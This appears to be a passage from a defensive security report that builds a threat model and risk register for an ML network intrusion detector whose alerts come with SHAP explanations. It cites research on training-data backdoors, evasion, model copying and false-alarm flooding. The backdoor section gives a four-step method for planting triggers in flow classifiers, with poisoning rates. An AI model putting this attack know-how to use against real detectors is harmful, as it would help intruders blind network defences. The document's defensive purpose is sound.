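**Data collection.** An intruder in a client's network can add a trigger to harmless traffic, which may then enter the weekly sample with the label "benign". In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing only 0.001% of the training data, which would be 20 records here. Features that measure the time between packets worked as triggers even when very few records were poisoned, while features that count packets per second needed more.

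One dishonest participant does not always harm the others. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three organisations trained trees separately and combined them into a shared detector. When one organisation reversed 60% of its training labels, its own detection accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector remained stable. The provider here pools all its clients' records instead, so the result doesn't justify a lower impact rating.

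**Feature extraction.** The detector computes its features over 30-second windows. An intruder who sends 900 megabytes in small connections over 24 hours puts about 0.3 megabytes into each of the day's 2,880 windows. The intruder can do this without seeing the detector's explanations, just by guessing that it measures traffic over short periods.

**Deployment.** An intruder who can read a client's logs learns which three features exposed an attack. The main evidence for this threat is the black-box attack by Okada and colleagues and the SHAP-guided experiment by Mangiacapre and colleagues. Attackers also have alternatives. The attack in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) relies on the attacker's own substitute models, and Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) propose another attack for black-box conditions in *Vulnerability Disclosure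 through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*.

A client could also use the service's answers to copy the detector. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help attackers do this, using six datasets and five types of model. Attackers who used SHAP or LIME rankings to choose which features to vary had no systematic advantage over those who chose at random. LIME also reveals the values at which it divides a feature into ranges, and these improved some copies by up to 41 percentage points, but attackers could calculate similar values from their own data.

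Moreira, Rocha and colleagues, in *Roubo de Modelo para Ataque Adversarial em Sistemas de Detecção de Intrusão*, steal an intrusion detector by training a copy whose feature contributions match the original's. Three feature names give an attacker much less to match. The attackers in the experiments by Magara and colleagues also received probabilities, while this service returns only verdicts, so its detector should be harder to copy either way.

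An attacker may even want to cause false alarms. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) used a compromised device to send harmless messages in MQTT, a protocol common in industrial equipment. Between 80% and 100% of the messages triggered false alarms, although the attacker knew nothing about the model's internals. The researchers estimate that such alarms could delay the investigation of genuine alerts by up to two hours in a day. In this service, the factory is the client most exposed to this attack.

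**Monitoring.** An insider could replace the 500 reference records that SHAP uses, so that suspicious traffic appears routine. Analysts might not notice, because explanations of network detectors already vary a good deal. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 pairs of detector and explanation settings on each of four datasets. The average overlap between top-five feature lists was 0.17 to 0.32, where 1 means identical lists. Some of this variation came from differences between the detectors, but LIME and SHAP also disagreed about a single neural network (rank correlation −0.14).

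Explanation methods may test a detector on impossible traffic, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags. A model that behaves differently on such traffic can then produce a false explanation, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a method uses only valid inputs, two models that behave identically on those inputs get the same explanation, which prevents this attack. Using only valid inputs does not protect against an insider who chooses valid but unrepresentative reference records.

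Readers can also misinterpret a correct explanation. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports including SHAP values in forensic reports but warns that they do not show causes and cannot prove malicious intent. A client's manager who sees "bytes sent: +0.42" next to an employee's device number may not know this.

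**Retraining.** Attackers can poison the feedback even if analysts label every alert correctly. As a defence, Ahsan and Liu trained detectors on their harmless MQTT messages. The detectors then classified those messages correctly but became much worse at recognising several kinds of real attack. Weekly retraining could have the same effect, because analysts would mark the false alarms as benign and the detector would learn to accept traffic that resembles an attack. Ahsan and Liu did not test this as an attack, so the evidence is indirect.

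*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a related attack on malware detectors, in which attackers obtain harmful training labels from trusted antivirus products. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such corruption can last because a detector that learns continually consults its stored records at every update. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), the field still lacks an auditable way to feed analysts' findings back into detectors without letting attackers create blind spots.

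The provider leaves membership inference out of the register and records why. Its contracts already state that it trains on every client's traffic, so learning that a client's records were in the training data would reveal little.

### The rating rule

In FRAME, Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's feasibility by its success rate in earlier research and its impact. That requires a database of published attacks, so the provider uses a simpler rule:

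risk = likelihood × impact

| Score | Likelihood: what the attacker needs | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One compromised device and no testing | All 40 clients have the same blind spot |
| 4 | One compromised device and some testing | The detector misses an intrusion at one client |
| 3 | A stolen account or document, or weeks of preparation | Confidential data leaks, genuine alerts wait for hours, or someone faces a false accusation |
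| 2 | An insider's access, or months of preparation | Analysts lose a day's work |
| 1 | Access that no known attacker has | Almost none |

When a threat, such as a misread explanation, has no attacker, its likelihood depends on how often it happens, and once a year counts as 3. A risk that scores 15 or more requires action this month, and one that scores 8 to 14 requires action this quarter. The provider accepts lower risks until something changes.

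Each threat also gets a grade for its evidence, which does not affect its score. Grade A means the attack used valid network traffic. Grade B means researchers tested the attack on security data but may have changed only the numbers in it. Grade C means the evidence is indirect or comes from another field.

### The risk register

The first table describes the threats, and the second gives their ratings and controls. Threats 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 involve explanations.

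| No. | Threat | Stage | Asset | Attacker | Acquisition path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoor in the weekly sample | Data collection | Model | Malicious client | Derived by the attacker |
| 2 | Slow upload across many windows | Feature extraction | Client's data | Intruder at a client | None needed |
| 3 | Evasion guided by three feature names | Deployment | Client's network | Malicious client | Released by the target |
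| 4 | Copying the detector | Deployment | Model | Malicious client | Released by the target |
| 5 | Flood of false alarms | Deployment | Analysts' time | Intruder at a client | None needed |
| 6 | Replaced SHAP reference records | Monitoring | Explanations | Insider | Privileged access |
| 7 | Alerts closed from a stolen analyst account | Monitoring | Clients' networks and labels | Outsider | None needed |
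| 8 | Stolen monthly report | Monitoring | Client's traffic data | Outsider | Someone else's report |
| 9 | SHAP values taken as proof of guilt | Monitoring | Employee's reputation | None | Someone else's report |
| 10 | Correctly labelled false alarms weaken the detector | Retraining | Model | Feedback poisoner | None needed |

| No. | Evidence | Likelihood × impact | Control | Owner | Risk left |
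|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: the 2023 flow-poisoning study described below | 3 × 5 = 15 | Comparison with a trusted model; limits on one-client patterns | Head of data science | 10 |
| 2 | None cited; a trial upload would test it | 5 × 4 = 20 | Daily and monthly totals per device | Head of network engineering | 12 |
| 3 | A: Okada and colleagues | 4 × 4 = 16 | A broad category instead of feature names | Product manager | 12 |
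| 4 | C: Magara and colleagues | 3 × 3 = 9 | Contract terms; no scores in answers | Product manager | 9 |
| 5 | A: Ahsan and Liu | 4 × 3 = 12 | One ticket for similar alerts from a device | Head of analysts | 8 |
| 6 | B: Mia and Pritom | 2 × 4 = 8 | Checksum; two people approve changes | Head of data science | 4 |
| 7 | Break-ins with stolen passwords | 3 × 5 = 15 | Hardware login keys; checks on closed alerts | Security officer | 10 |
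| 8 | C: the reconstruction attack described below | 3 × 3 = 9 | No SHAP values; deletion after 90 days | Privacy officer | 3 |
| 9 | C: a warning, with no measurements | 3 × 3 = 9 | Client must examine the traffic before acting | Privacy officer | 6 |
| 10 | C: indirect, from Ahsan and Liu | 3 × 5 = 15 | Test on a fixed set of old attacks before release | Head of data science | 10 |

The figures for remaining risk are estimates until the provider tests the controls. The highest remaining risks are slow uploads and evasion, which score 12 each. An intruder can respond to daily totals by sending data even more slowly, and can look for other ways past the detector by trial and error. The provider's managing director should accept these risks in writing or pay for further controls, since the owners listed in the register cannot make that decision for the clients.

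### A stolen report, where withholding helps

Suppose a thief finds the hospital's March report in an insurer's mailbox. The provider's reporting program requested the explanations in the report, which concern the hospital and its staff, and the thief is the adversary. For one alert, the report lists a contribution of +0.42 for bytes sent, but it doesn't include how much any device uploaded.

The thief may be able to infer the missing value. Luo and colleagues' *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) describes an attack that can reconstruct important features after about 100 queries to the service. One version requires no background data. The thief can't make those queries through a client's software, because that software returns only feature names.

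A dishonest client could instead supply examples by comparing its own monthly reports with its traffic. The 4,000 weekly findings come to about 100 per client each week, so one client would have more than 400 examples after a month without sending any extra queries.

The evidence gets grade C because this kind of attack has mostly threatened tables of personal or financial records, and the thief sees only five of 60 contributions. The likelihood is 3 because the thief needs a stolen document, and the impact is 3 because confidential traffic data leaks, which gives a risk of 9.

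Without the SHAP values, the thief would have only a list of dates and device numbers. The thief never had the hospital's traffic, so they can't calculate the missing values. The impact falls to 1 and the risk to 3, so withholding the SHAP values is worthwhile.

If a client needs a full explanation for a formal investigation, the provider can still supply one for that incident on request. Deleting old reports also limits the damage if someone breaks into the portal. At 40 reports a month, the portal would hold 1,440 after three years, but about 120 if the provider deleted each one after 90 days.

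### A planted backdoor, where withholding barely helps

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, planted backdoors in detectors that also read totals over 30-second windows. As in the 2021 attack on malware detectors, the attacker can't choose the labels. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the features and chooses the eight most important ones.
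2. The attacker picks values for them that are easy to reach by adding connections, since removing existing traffic is not an option.
3. The attacker finds a series of recorded connections that produces similar values. These connections are the trigger.
4. Software on a compromised device repeats the connections amid harmless traffic.

With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, up to 70% of malicious test records carrying the trigger got past a boosted-tree detector. With 1% poisoned, the best version of the attack reached 95%. The detectors' F1 scores on clean data changed by less than 0.037 on average.

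For the provider, 0.1% is 2,000 records. If all clients contribute equally, each supplies 900 of the unreviewed records per week. An intruder who puts the trigger into a fifth of one client's traffic would add about 180 poisoned records a week and reach 2,000 in about 11 weeks. All of them would still be in the training data, because records stay for 50 weeks.

The attack takes weeks to prepare, so its likelihood is 3. Its impact is 5 because all the clients share the detector, which gives a risk of 15. Withholding explanations would hardly reduce this risk. In the experiments, the attackers also ranked features by training a decision tree on their own data, without querying the target, and on average SHAP rankings worked no better than the tree's. The score therefore stays at 15, and the provider should spend its money on checking the training data and the new model.

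One check, from Spelter and colleagues, compares each new model with a baseline trained on a small set of trusted records. It changes one feature at a time and records how easily attack traffic passes each model. If changing a feature helps attacks pass only the new model, that feature may be part of a trigger. The method worked well when the trigger was a flow's duration, which scored 1.07 against 0.67 for the next feature. But when the trigger was the total time between incoming packets, a feature outside the trigger scored slightly higher, 0.91 against 0.89. Analysts should investigate several of the highest-scoring features.

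The provider can also limit the influence of patterns that appear at only one client. *WAPP* (2026) supports this kind of filtering, although it concerns firewalls that learn which web requests to allow. In one test, malicious requests making up 0.5% of the traffic broke the learned rules for a username field. On another test set, filtering by signals such as the number of sources and the spread over time raised resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. However, this filtering would also limit some genuine patterns that appear at only one client, such as the factory's MQTT traffic.

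### The same register without explanations

If the provider had left explanations out of its threat model, two threats would disappear and two others would get lower ratings:

| Threat | Risk with explanations | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Evasion | 16 | 12, because the intruder needs weeks of trial and error |
| 6. Replaced SHAP reference records | 8 | No entry |
| 8. Stolen report | 9 | 3, as a list of dates and device numbers |
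| 9. SHAP values taken as proof | 9 | No entry |

The other six ratings would stay the same. The slow upload would still come first, with a risk of 20, and the provider would still need hardware login keys and tests of each new model. But four decisions would change:

| Decision | With explanations | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| What clients' software receives | A broad category, such as "unusual upload" | Three feature names per alert |
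| What monthly reports contain | No SHAP values, and deletion after 90 days | SHAP values, kept indefinitely |
| Who can change SHAP's reference records | Two people must approve | Any data scientist |
| When a client can act on an alert about an employee | After examining the traffic | No rule |

The lower ratings would be wrong, because the service would still be releasing the explanations. A provider could make this mistake even with a careful rating method. In FRAME's questionnaire, the provider selects what feedback an attacker gets from the deployed model: full access, scores, decisions or nothing. No option covers the three feature names in an explanation, so the provider would have to choose "decisions", and FRAME would then set the risk of every score-based attack to zero.

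The rating for evasion is the least certain of the four, because Mangiacapre and colleagues compared SHAP only with random changes. The provider should run the three-way test on its own detector before deciding how much useful detail to withhold from its clients.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can test the threat model without repeating all the work:

1. Choose one alert and trace every copy of its explanation, including logs, screenshots, backups and reports sent to insurers.
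2. Compare the list of accounts that can open the analysts' console with the 15 analysts who are supposed to have access.
3. Rate two threats from the written scale without looking at the original scores. If the results differ by more than a point, the descriptions on the scale are too vague.
4. For each threat that involves an explanation, ask what the attacker would do without it.
5. Open the studies cited as evidence, and check what data they used and whether the altered traffic would still work.
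6. Match each control to the acquisition path it blocks, then try to get around it.
7. Look for lifecycle stages with no entries, and ask for the reason.

Some entries are signs of a poor threat model:

| Entry | What is wrong with it | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| "The attacker has black-box access" | It could mean verdicts alone or verdicts with SHAP values | The six-part description |
| "Research shows that explanations reveal training data", citing image experiments | Results from images may not apply to flow records | Grade C, with a plan to test the provider's own data |
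| "Query limits protect the monthly reports" | A thief with a stolen report sends no queries | Fewer details and earlier deletion |
| "Reviewed every January" | The provider releases about 52 new models between reviews | Tests at each retraining, and a list of events that require a revision |

At each weekly retraining for this service, the provider should compare the new model with the trusted one and test it on old attacks. If the new model fails either check, the provider should hold it back and review the entries for backdoors and feedback poisoning.

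The provider should revise the threat model whenever it adds clients with different equipment, new recipients of explanations or new explanation features. If it began sending counterfactuals to clients' software, for example, an intruder could learn from them an upload size that would have passed. The likelihood of evasion might then rise from 4 to 5 and the risk from 16 to 20, so the provider should revise the entry before it releases the feature.
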